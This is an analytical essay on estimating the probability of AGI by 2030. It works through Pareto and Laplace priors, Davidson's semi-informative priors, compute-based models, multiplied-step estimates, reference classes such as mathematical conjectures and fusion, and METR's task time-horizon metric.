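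In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) used the Pareto distribution to predict a different date, when researchers will have a clear idea of how much work remains. They compare AI to an aircraft and ask when it "will start taxiing to the runway" rather than when it will take off (quoted in MIRI's notice of the work, *New Paper*).

One of their justifications for the Pareto form is that the hazard rate is unknown. If the yearly hazard is a constant λ, the chance of waiting at least *t* more years is e^(−λ*t*). If someone starts with every value of λ equally likely and *T* years pass without success, averaging over λ gives a chance of *T*/(*T* + *t*), which is a Pareto distribution with α = 1. Giving small values of λ more weight at the start leads to a smaller α.

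According to a machine-written abstract of the paper, the model gave a 13% chance of taxiing within 30 years. If the count starts in 1956, that implies an α of about 1/3, which gives a 1.8% chance for the four years to the end of 2030. These figures assume that taxiing hasn't begun. People who expect AGI by about 2030 would say it has, because they think they can extend a measured trend to a stated target. Sceptics doubt that anyone can make such a projection.

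The Pareto form also puts far more probability in the near future than people might expect from its median. With α = 1 and 70 years of failure, the median wait is another 70 years, and the chance of success in the next four years is 5.4%. Under a normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years, that chance is about 0.025%. Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that people should put more emphasis on short-term plans under a Pareto distribution than under a less skewed one.

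### From Laplace's rule to Davidson's

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of success. Laplace expressed ignorance by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then the average of (1 − *p*)^*n* over all those values, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of *n* + 1 failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next trial also fails, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and so the chance that it succeeds is

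1/(*n* + 2).

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an easy way to remember this. The probability is the share of successes, including one imaginary success and one imaginary failure from before the count began.

After *n* failed trials, the chance of at least one success in the next *k* trials is *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1). If each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop counts as a trial, there were 70 failures by the end of 2026, so the chance of AGI in the following four years is 4/75, or about 5.3%.

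But at the time of the Dartmouth workshop, the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. Ambitious research hardly ever succeeds that fast. The ten-year figure also rises to 99% if a trial is a month instead of a year, though nothing about AI has changed. After 70 years the length of a trial hardly matters (monthly trials give 5.4% by 2030), but the unreasonably high starting probability still inflates the estimate.

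Davidson fixes this by letting the user choose the first-trial probability, which he writes as 1/*N*. A second setting, *v*, controls how fast failure changes the user's mind. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* = 2 and *v* = 1. Davidson calls *v* the number of virtual successes, and chooses it by judging which updates look sensible. Suppose someone starts at 1/100 a year and sees 50 years of failure. Her estimate falls to 1/600 if *v* = 0.1, even though 50 failures shouldn't have surprised her much, and only to 1/105 if *v* = 10. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and the choice within that range makes little difference here.

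If *v* = 1, a first-trial probability of 1/*N* means even odds of success within the first *N* − 1 trials. The chance of success in the next *k* trials after *n* failures is

*k*/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1).

| First-trial probability | Chance, seen from the start, of AGI within 50 years | By end of 2030, counting from 1956 | By end of 2030, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 5.3% | 12.9% |
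| 1/100 | 34% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Davidson's preferred range is 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, which he draws from the record of other ambitious technologies and of mathematical conjectures. (Epoch AI's guide gives his best first-trial probability as 4%. That is a slip, because 4% is his chance of AGI by 2036 when trials are years.)

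He considers 2000 as a starting date because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable at about that time. A later start leaves fewer failures to count, which greatly changes the estimate of someone who expected quick success but hardly affects anyone else's. An early start adds fewer failures than the number of years suggests, because technology changed slowly for most of history. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, which would mean about 7,000 yearly failures, but if each year counts in proportion to technological progress, the years before 1956 amount to only about 139 modern ones.

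Seventy years of failure can by themselves lower the probability of AGI within four years to about 5%, but not much further. Someone who says 1% is relying mainly on a belief that AGI was always going to be very hard. That belief may be right, but it needs separate support.

### Counting researchers or computing power

A calendar year is a crude unit of effort for a field that has grown so much, so Davidson repeats the calculation with two other definitions of a trial. One is a 1% rise in the total number of researcher-years so far, and the other is a 1% rise in the computing power, or compute, used to train the largest system so far. He uses percentages because his uncertainty about the required effort spans several factors of ten, so doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 units should count as much as doubling from 100,000 to 200,000.

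Counting researchers raises the estimated probability of AGI because AI has grown faster than most fields. The number of AI papers rose by about 11% a year over two decades, while American research as a whole grew by about 4.3% a year. AI therefore completes about two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field. If the first-trial probability is 1/300 per ordinary research year, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 rises from 1.1% to about 2%.

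Compute has grown much faster still. Using evidence from image recognition, Davidson guesses that one doubling of total research is equivalent to about five doublings of compute. Even at that ratio, the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 count as roughly 36 ordinary research years if the largest training run costs $100 million by 2036, and about 69 if it costs $100 billion. For compute, he also puts half the weight on a recent starting date, which reduces the number of past failures that count against success.

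His central estimates for AGI by 2036 are 4% counting years, 8% counting researchers and 15% counting compute. He gives each of these models a weight of 30% and assigns the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from models that predicted AGI by 2020. The result is the 8% quoted in the first section (range 1% to 18%). His central distribution reaches only 20% by 2100.

Davidson also tries a log-uniform prior over compute. The low end is the compute needed to run a brain-sized system for two weeks while people find the bugs, about 10^21 operations. The high end is Cotra's figure for all the computation in nervous systems during evolution, 10^41 operations. He assigns a 20% chance that even 10^41 wouldn't be enough. The resulting probability of AGI by 2036 is 15% if spending grows slowly and 29% if it grows fast.

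A reader can do the same for 2030 without accepting those limits. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year for four years, which is a 625-fold increase, or 2.8 factors of ten. (The section after next discusses whether it can keep growing that fast.) If the remaining difficulty is log-uniform over 12 factors of ten, the chance of AGI in those years is 2.8/12, or about 23%. The table gives the results for other widths and kinds of effort.

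| What counts as effort | Growth in four years | Chance if 6 factors of ten remain | If 12 remain | If 30 remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, growing fivefold a year | 2.8 factors of ten | 47% | 23% | 9% |
| Compute, doubling every year | 1.2 factors of ten | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| Total researcher-years, growing 11% a year | 0.18 factors of ten | 3% | 1.5% | 0.6% |

With six factors of ten remaining, the same formula gives 47% if the input is compute and 3% if it is researcher-years. The comparison is slightly unfair, since few people would spread their estimate of the researcher-years needed over as many factors of ten as their estimate of the compute. But even if only two factors of ten remained for researcher-years, the chance would be 9%. Anyone who quotes a probability from a model like this should therefore first say which input it uses.

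All the compute figures assume that more compute will produce the progress still needed for AGI. If AGI depends on an idea that larger training runs won't reveal, laboratories could increase compute a thousandfold and be no closer. A reader who gives the assumption a 50% chance of being true, and sees no other route to AGI by 2030, would halve the figures, so that 23% becomes about 12%.

### When the goal looks far away

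As described so far, these models always allow some chance of success in the next moment, even though people can often see that it won't happen. For example, nobody knows how hard fusion is, but spending another $100 on it today will almost certainly not achieve it. Davidson concedes that this problem makes his short-term figures too high, since the best AI systems when he wrote were nowhere near AGI. A reader at the end of 2026 has to make that judgement again about far more capable systems.

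The box model can easily include a minimum compute requirement. Suppose 12 factors of ten remain, but the reader is sure that AGI needs at least ten times the present compute. She can remove the first factor from the box, which lowers the chance of AGI within four years from 23% to 1.8/11, or 16%. If she is sure that AGI needs at least a hundred times the present compute, the chance falls to 8%, and if she is sure that it needs at least a thousand times, the chance falls to zero.

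A well-founded estimate of how much work remains before AGI is more useful than any refinement of the prior. But the remaining work is hard to judge, because one part of the problem may contain nearly all the difficulty. A field can finish nine of the ten items on its list and still have most of the work ahead. Many faults in current systems also don't necessarily mean that AGI is far off, since a single advance might remove most of them.

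### Several missing ideas

If AGI needs several separate advances, it should be less likely than any one of them. Suppose researchers have a 30% chance of finding each of two independent ideas within four years. If they can look for both at once, the chance of finding both in that time is 9%. If they can't start on the second until they have the first, the chance drops to about 5%.

Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rises when he divides AGI into parts. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the estimate is 4.2% for one part, 5.4% for two and 6.9% for a hundred. He keeps the chance of AGI in the first hundred years of work at about 25% because he chose that figure with the number of parts in mind. Having many parts makes success very unlikely in the early decades, so more of the 25% falls later in the century, and 2020 to 2036 is fairly late. He also assumes only that at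 least one part was missing in 2020.

The result therefore depends on how many ideas remain. Someone who can name three missing ideas and show that they are separate has good grounds for a low probability, and a much stronger case than someone who merely suspects that more than one is missing. If it is equally likely that one idea remains or that two remain in sequence, the four-year chance in the example is about 17%, much closer to 30% than it would be if we were confident that two remain.

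The chance of finding both ideas also depends on whether they are independent. They might both be easy or both be hard. If these cases are equally likely, and each idea has a 55% chance of being found in the easy case and 5% in the hard case, each still has a 30% chance overall. But the chance of finding both is about 15%, compared with 9% if they were independent, because finding one is a sign that the other is easy.

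### Multiplying ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, carried this kind of reasoning much further. They listed ten things that must all happen, estimated the probability of each given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied these probabilities to get 0.4%. They wrote the paper for a contest whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

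| Step | Probability, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI don't derail it | 90% |
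| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The figure is low partly because the definition is demanding. Their transformative AGI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies must have deployed it at scale by 2043. Davidson's AGI needs no robots or mass production. Multiplying the probabilities of only the first three steps gives 3.8%, nearly ten times the original figure.

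The 16% for running costs is the lowest number in the table, and it depends on a disputed estimate of how much computation the brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. Davidson uses a median of 10^15 operations a second, from his colleague Joe Carlsmith. If the lower estimate is right, most of that gap disappears and 16% is much too low. But even raising it to 100% would only increase the total to 2.5%.

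A more general criticism is that the steps can compensate for one another. Suppose AGI needs a total improvement of six orders of magnitude, and software and hardware each have even odds of contributing at least three. The chance that both do is 25%. But a large gain in software can make up for a small one in hardware, so if the uncertainty about each is symmetrical, the chance that the total reaches six is 50%. AI that could do research might also speed up the work on chips and robots.

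Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated much of this. They admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low result, and that it fails if the steps leave out parallel routes or if the probabilities aren't truly conditional. They say they avoided both errors by keeping the steps generic and by assuming that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories much faster and face a higher risk of war and regulation.

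It is very hard to estimate ten conditional probabilities correctly, though. Suppose the world is equally likely to be favourable, with a 90% chance of success at each of ten steps, or unfavourable, with a 30% chance at each. Taken alone, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. The correct probability that all ten succeed is about 17%, because in the favourable world they do so more than a third of the time. A forecaster who conditions the tenth step on the success of the first nine should give it nearly 90%.

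Their list is useful for finding where two people disagree. But an estimate of 0.4% requires much more knowledge than the cautious-looking probabilities behind it suggest. Being that confident would take strong evidence that the calculation's structure has no mistake that matters.

### Impossible, or badly attempted

A log-uniform or Pareto prior assumes that the problem has a solution. If the reader thinks it may not, she can multiply by the probability that it does. This probability should fall as failures accumulate. Suppose she began in 1956 with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, and otherwise a first-trial probability of 1/300. If AGI is possible, there was an 81% chance of seeing none in 70 years. If it is impossible, there was a 100% chance. By the end of 2026 her probability of impossibility is therefore

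0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.81) ≈ 24%.

That lowers her chance of AGI by the end of 2030 from 1.1% to 0.8%. The adjustment is larger for someone who had expected quick success. In Davidson's version, a person who began with a first-trial probability of 1/10 should have been 67% sure by 2020 that AGI is impossible. He takes this as a reason to begin with a lower number.

A lack of success can also mean that people have been trying the wrong thing. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, the economist Nicholas Wu (2026) models someone who can work on an existing approach or use resources to think of a new one. The solver can't observe whether an approach is valid or flawed, or whether the problem is easy or hard. Flawed approaches never work, and valid ones succeed faster when the problem is easy. Wu gives AGI as an example, since a researcher may not know which design to use or how large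 the system must be.

Suppose an approach has an even chance of being valid and the problem an even chance of being easy. A decade's work on a valid approach succeeds with 80% probability if the problem is easy and 20% if it is hard. If a decade passes without success, the chance that the approach is valid falls from 50% to 33%, and the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 60%. Another decade on the same approach then has an 11% chance of success, compared with 25% at the start. A decade on a new approach has a 22% chance, only slightly lower than before the failure.

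This weakens any argument that counts 70 years of failure equally against every method. Decades of work on hand-written rules provide some evidence about how hard AGI is, but much less about whether large neural networks can reach it. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to start the count later, as in the last column of the table of first-trial probabilities. However, the earlier failures are still evidence that the problem is hard, and a hard problem slows every approach.

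Wu also finds that the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and going back to abandoned ones. As the solver comes to think the problem is hard, an earlier failure becomes weaker evidence that the approach was flawed. If the difficulty were known, it would never make sense to go back. So if researchers once gave up on a method, or today's laboratories neglect it, that is weak evidence that it can't lead to AGI.

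### What ignorance rules out

Sceptics often argue that confident short timelines are unjustified because nobody knows how hard AGI is. That conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise also counts against confidence in a late date. Anyone who says AGI almost certainly won't come by 2030 is claiming to know something about *D*, namely that it is almost certainly large.

The box model shows how much each side has to claim. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 requires that only about 3.1 factors of ten remain and that compute is certain to produce the missing progress. Demski's earlier 60% would require no more than about 4.7 factors. A figure under 4%, like Benson-Tilsen's, would require at least 70 factors if compute were all that mattered. If 12 factors remained, he would have to be at least 83% sure that compute won't supply what is missing.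 He has arguments for being that sure, and they need testing. Because they concern what AGI requires, not knowing how difficult AGI is can't replace them.

The philosopher Toby Ord reaches a similar conclusion in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026. He forecasts transformative AI, loosely meaning AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. His median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, and he puts the chance of arrival in the next five years at about one in five. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in August, reports the same median and adds that Ord couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

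Ord also warns that a wide distribution doesn't justify picking a favourite date. If a mayor hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, he can't act as if it won't erupt just because experts find that credible too. Some people known for early forecasts also have wide distributions. Ord reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

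A reader could set her own starting probability by weighting the models according to how far she trusts compute as the measure of effort. If counting years or researchers gives about 1.5% for AGI by the end of 2030, and the compute box with 12 factors of ten gives 23%, then a 40% weight on the compute model gives 0.6 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 23%, or about 10%. A weight of 10% gives about 4%, and a weight of 80% gives about 19%.

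## Choosing comparison cases for the base rate

Davidson compares AGI with other things people have tried to invent or discover, and from this estimates a first-trial probability of 1/1000 to 1/100 for a year of ordinary research. Epoch AI considers these reference classes, together with the adjustment for growing inputs, the most important part of his framework. Davidson thinks another reasonable probability distribution would change the near-term result by less than a factor of two, while moving from the bottom to the top of his range raises it about sixfold.

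| Reference class | Cases | Basis for the rate | First-trial probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious field is trying to build | Eleven past advances | Median wait of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 is conservative, 1/50 optimistic | Most |
| Transformative technology that fields are working towards now | About ten | Fewer than 0.5 arrivals expected per decade | Below 1/100 | Little |
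| Past technology that transformed work and society | Two revolutions | Two in 10,000 years, adjusted for the pace of progress | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | AI Impacts' collection | 1 in 170 solved per year | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson combined these by judgement. He considers each argument fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

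### Mathematical conjectures

The conjectures have the best data, so they are the clearest example of how to get a rate from a list of cases. AI Impacts looked at how long notable conjectures take to be resolved and did not select them for difficulty. According to Davidson, it found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1-in-170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. If that rate is constant, half of all conjectures are still open after 118 years and 17% after 300.

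A common mistake is to average only the conjectures that mathematicians have solved. Take five famous ones as they stood in 2020. Fermat's last theorem had taken 357 years, the four-colour theorem 124 and the Poincaré conjecture 99. Goldbach's conjecture had been open for 278 years and the Riemann hypothesis for 161. The three solved problems alone suggest a rate of 3 in 580 years, or 1/193. But mathematicians also spent 439 years failing to settle the other two, and those years belong in the total:

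rate = number solved / total years open, solved or not = 3/1,019 ≈ 1/340.

So leaving out the open problems nearly doubles the rate. (Five famous conjectures are not a fair sample, and AI Impacts' faster rate is a better guide to the whole class.)

Even a complete list of notable conjectures has biases. A conjecture that someone proves within a month rarely becomes notable, which makes the class look harder than mathematical questions in general. Years of neglect also count the same as years of intense work. Finally, a conjecture counts as settled if it is disproved, but a proof that AGI is impossible would not count as achieving AGI.

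The old rate may also be outdated for mathematics itself. Fortune (2026) reported in July that an AI model had resolved a problem open since 1939, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August that another model had solved three more of Paul Erdős's problems.

The comparison with AGI assumes that AGI may need a deep insight, such as a new kind of algorithm. Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI, so he gives this class the least weight. One academic reviewer of his report thought the data were more relevant than that, because they bear on how often breakthroughs happen at all, but added that the answer depends heavily on what counts as a breakthrough. That seems right, and it limits how much anyone can learn from 1/170. The figure is irrelevant if AGI needs only engineering, and too high if AGI needs several insights in a row.

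### Ambitious technologies

Davidson gives most weight to ambitious goals that a serious field is explicitly pursuing. His supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists the cases with their dates.

| Advance | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy, to the atom bomb | 1930 | 1945 | 15 |
| How DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 1927 | 1957 | 30 |
| Most of today's classes of antibiotics | 1900 | 1962 | 62 |
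| Flight, to the Moon landing and the jumbo jet | 1900 | 1969 | 69 |
| First general-purpose digital computer to 3 billion internet users | 1945 | 2015 | 70 |
| Standard model of particle physics | 1895 | 1970 | 75 |
| Electrification of the US and Britain | 1880 | 1960 | 80 |
| Periodic table | 1789 | 1871 | 82 |
| DNA again, to gene editing | 1927 | 2020 | 93 |
| Solar panels, to 2.6% of the world's electricity | 1881 | 2017 | 136 |
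| Steam engines, to 80% of US power | 1712 | 1860 | 148 |

The eleven waits, with DNA counted twice, have a median of 75 years and a mean of 78. Waits of that length suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50.

Four of the waits on the list (the internet, electrification, solar panels and steam) are weak comparisons because they mostly measure how long an existing invention took to spread. AGI as Davidson defines it only has to exist at an affordable price, so it would count before it was widely adopted. The standard model is also a weak comparison, because nobody in 1895 was trying to write it down. Physicists found it by exploring, and the supplement acknowledges that exploration may succeed more often than pursuit of a goal set in advance.

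The largest problem is that every case on the list succeeded. Davidson allows for this by dividing his conservative estimate by three, from 1/100 to about 1/300. Applying the method used for the conjectures shows what that correction assumes. Eleven successes in 860 years is a rate of 1/78 per year. Cutting that rate to a third would require adding about 1,720 years of failure, or 23 goals that serious fields pursued for 75 years each and never reached. That is roughly two unlisted failures for every success. Nobody has compiled a list of such failures, so the true ratio could easily be one or ten. At ten failures per success, the rate would be about 1/830.

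Davidson offers two reasons to think that AGI resembles the successes. First, scientists seldom work seriously for decades on something hopeless, and most experts believe AGI is feasible. Second, the human brain proves that general intelligence can exist, though it leaves open whether a machine can have it. These are fair points, but a long effort is weaker evidence of promise than it sounds, since fusion researchers have kept at it for about as long as AI researchers have.

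### Flight, the chain reaction and fusion

Experts have sometimes been very pessimistic just before a success. Wilbur Wright recalled in 1908 that he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as moonshine, and within a day or so Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In early 1939, by Szilard's account, Enrico Fermi put the chance that uranium could sustain a chain reaction at about 10%. Fermi's team achieved one in December 1942.

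Fusion, by contrast, has taken longer than predicted. Homi Bhabha, who presided over the 1955 Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. By the end of 2026, no power station ran on fusion.

People who expect AGI soon often cite the stories about Wright and Rutherford, while sceptics cite the one about fusion. But we remember Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away only because he flew two years later. Many people have made similar predictions and been right, and their stories are rarely repeated. Suppose experts call a goal distant 40% of the time when success is less than five years away, and 80% of the time when it isn't. Hearing them call it distant should then lower a 10% estimate of success within five years to about 5%. Their pessimism is evidence against early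 success, but too weak to rule it out.

The same three goals show how much depends on when one starts the clock.

| Goal | Achieved | Years from a late start | Years from an early start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | 1903 | 3 (the Wrights' first glider, 1900) | 104 (George Cayley's fixed-wing design, 1799) |
| Nuclear chain reaction | 1942 | 9 (Szilard's idea, 1933) | 46 (discovery of radioactivity, 1896) |
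| Fusion power | Not by end of 2026 | 75 (early American reactor research, 1951) | 106 (Arthur Eddington's suggestion that fusion powers the stars, 1920) |

The late starts give two successes in 87 years, a rate of 1/44, and the early starts give a rate of 1/128. A sceptic could go back even further; the reviewers of Davidson's report, for example, suggested timing flight from the ancient Greeks.

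It is just as hard to decide what counts as success. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a target after delivering 2.05 megajoules to it with lasers. Someone could call that a success after 71 years, although the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. The same problem applies to AGI. A forecaster who compares a loosely defined AGI with a strictly defined fusion plant, or the reverse, can change the base rate substantially without noticing.

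The cases also differ in how much effort went into them. Hardly anyone worked on aircraft for most of the century after Cayley, while research on the chain reaction eventually had the backing of a government at war. American spending on magnetic fusion peaked around 1980 and then fell for many years. A year of fusion research in 1995 should therefore count for less than a year in which a field doubles its budget, and fusion's 75 years of failure somewhat overstate how hard the problem is.

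### Technologies that transform society

In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson counts two past developments that changed work and society as much as AGI might: the Neolithic Revolution (the start of farming) and the Industrial Revolution. Two in 10,000 years is a rate of 1/5,000 a year, far below his preferred range. But he gets 1/130 a year if he assumes that the chance of a transformation in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, which gives modern years much more weight. This is equivalent to two transformations in about 260 years of progress at a modern pace.

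He treats 1/130 as an upper limit, since AGI in particular must be less likely than transformative technology in general. The adjustment behind this figure is questionable because the Industrial Revolution itself sped up technological progress, so his measure of effort partly reflects one of the successes it should help to predict.

*The next technological revolution could come this century* adds an earlier event, the rise of *Homo sapiens*, and finds the record consistent with another revolution this century that takes only a few years. The gaps between these events have shrunk, from hundreds of thousands of years between the first humans and farming to about ten thousand between farming and industry. But three events are too few to establish a trend. They mainly show that a constant rate per year describes such events poorly, which weakens the argument that AGI would be too dramatic to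 happen soon.

Davidson uses his remaining class, the transformative technologies that people are working towards now, to check consistency. If AGI gets a certain probability because it is the goal of a serious field, then other such goals (perhaps fusion power and treatments that halt ageing) should get a similar one. He supposes that there are ten of them and that fewer than half of one should arrive per decade. That caps the average chance for each at 0.5/(10 × 10), or 1/200 a year. A goal that started at 1/100 would have dropped to 1/200 after a century of failure, so 1/100 is roughly the highest first-trial probability that avoids predicting too many inventions. If one expects only a quarter of a technology per decade, the highest first-trial probability falls to 1/300.

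This is a good test to apply to any base rate, but its inputs are guesses. Nobody knows whether the right list has five entries or fifty, and Davidson has very little confidence in the result.

### Disputes over which class to use

Someone who already has an opinion could find any of these classes, or another, natural. The reviewers suggested several that Davidson hadn't used, including hard business problems, the gradual automation of jobs, the growth of the world economy and "crazy-hard ancient ambitions". Davidson did not calculate the first-trial probabilities these would give.

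The ancient ambitions they named were immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. People have achieved only the last. If each had about 2,000 years of attempts, the success rate is about 1 in 12,000 per year, well under the 1 in 3,000 that Davidson thinks it is hard to go below. If the years before 1956 count as only 139 modern ones, as in the previous section, the rate is about 1 in 1,200, just outside his range. So most of the difference between Davidson and a sceptic who uses these cases comes from how they count the early years. The sceptic still has to explain why AGI is more like teleportation than the Moon landing, given that brains exist in nature and teleporters don't.

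Reviewers also objected to how Davidson presented his result. Two thought the central estimate in his draft, 7.3%, was far too precise for such vague inputs and wanted a wider range. The published report gives 8%, and Davidson says there that he doesn't consider more than one significant figure meaningful. The economist Robin Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, contrasted ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with others that make readers dig for them. Davidson's published version has tables of the inputs behind his low, central and high estimates, and an online tool for changing them. In it, he also acknowledges the selection bias in his list of successful fields, and the supplement gives the cases and the size of his correction.

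Another reviewer objected to combining the classes into a single probability. He would have kept a set of weighted probabilities and asked what to do in light of them. Davidson agreed that this can matter and gave an example. Suppose investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally plausible views, four hold that AGI is far and one that it is near. Someone who maximises expected value won't invest, because the expected value of investing is 3/5, which is less than 1. Someone who minimises the largest possible regret will invest, because that regret is 1 if they invest and 2 if they don't. Davidson said that he had wanted to begin with the simplest analysis, and that combining the views is fine for people who maximise expected value. He also accepted that his classes probably omit considerations nobody has thought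 of.

### A procedure for choosing

Forecasters can best avoid picking a convenient comparison class by listing the candidates before looking up any rates. They can note what each class shares with AGI and how much weight it deserves, then ask someone who disagrees with them to add at least one more. The next step is to define the start date, what counts as success and what counts as an attempt, and to apply the same rules to every case. The total includes goals that people have abandoned or are still pursuing, as well as those they have achieved.

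Suppose a reader chooses four classes of comparison cases and assigns each a first-trial probability. She gives 50% of the weight to ambitious technologies (1/300), 20% to conjectures (1/170), 10% to ancient ambitions (1/1,200) and 20% to past transformations (1/260, half the upper limit of 1/130). The weighted average is about 1/270. After 70 years of failure, the classes give chances of AGI by the end of 2030 from 0.3% to 1.6%, with a weighted average of 1.1%. She should report the range as well as the average because it shows how much the answer depends on her choice of cases.

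That 1.1% applies to a field with ordinary growth, but AI has at least three unusual features. One is that its inputs are growing very fast. As the previous section showed, counting researchers instead of years raises the estimate to about 2%, and counting computing power can raise it much further.

AI also earns money before reaching its goal, and revenue at the leading companies is already in the tens of billions of dollars a year. Fusion has never had such income, and its researchers depended for decades on governments to pay for machines that produced no power to sell. But the Wrights' gliders and Fermi's early uranium piles didn't make money either, so commercial value seems to do more to keep a field from being abandoned than to help it reach its goal sooner.

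The third feature is that researchers can measure progress. This helped Fermi enormously, because he knew that each fission had to cause at least one more on average, and his team could watch that number rise towards 1 as they improved the purity and layout of their materials. Fusion researchers have also had good measures and a clear target, but they have improved their results many thousandfold without building a power station. So measurable progress justifies a large adjustment only if people know what score would be enough and how difficult the remaining steps are, and in AI they disagree about both.

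The reader can estimate how much a feature should change the probability by asking how much more common it is among goals that people reached soon afterwards than among goals they didn't. If she thinks that 60% of the first group and 40% of the second made money along the way, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises her 2% estimate to 3%. Applying both adjustments to the whole range of estimates gives just under 1% to a little over 4%. She has no reason to adjust for measurable progress until she has examined what the measurements show.

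Features that point towards a longer wait need the same treatment. AGI may be more ambitious than anything on Davidson's list, and it may require thousands of separate systems for different tasks. He already considered both possibilities when he chose 1/300 over 1/100, so a reader who starts from 1/300 shouldn't lower it for them again. Likewise, rapid growth in computing power can't justify raising an estimate that already uses computing power as its measure of effort. Revenue overlaps with that growth because it helps pay for the computers.

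## Testing the argument for AGI by about 2030

How much weight to give AI's measured progress depends on what the measurements show and how broadly they apply, which base rates can't establish. People who expect AGI by about 2030 rest most of their case on these measurements. They argue that measured capability is rising fast and will keep rising for several more years. In their view, an AI that can complete long enough tasks will either have general ability or be able to automate AI research, and automated research would soon supply whatever is still missing.

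Benjamin Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025), written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sets out the full argument. Todd named four things that were improving AI: larger base models, training that rewards models for reasoning their way to correct answers, more time to think about each question, and software that gives models memory and tools. Companies had been increasing the computing power behind their leading models more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms made each unit of it about three times as effective each year. "Effective compute" was therefore growing about twelvefold a year. Todd expected this growth to last until at least 2028, when the trend suggested AI would be able to complete projects of several weeks.

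His argument did not require such systems to count as AGI. If they could do much of the work of AI research, they would in effect multiply the number of researchers, and the remaining gaps might close quickly. Otherwise, he expected progress to slow between 2028 and 2032 as money, power and talent ran short. He gave the two outcomes roughly even odds, but said his figure could vary between 30% and 80% "depending on the day".

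The AI Futures Project's model quantifies much the same chain, starting from a trend in task length. As Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes, the group called the data behind that trend "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Todd's case could still hold if the feedback loop is weak, since the trends alone lead him to expect AI that can complete projects of several weeks, but the model's dates for milestones beyond the automated coder depend heavily on the loop.

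### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. When an AI succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours.

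METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark automatically. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. (For the rest it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks.) It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, looks for cheating, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

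P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% gives an 80% horizon of *h* × 4^(−1/β).

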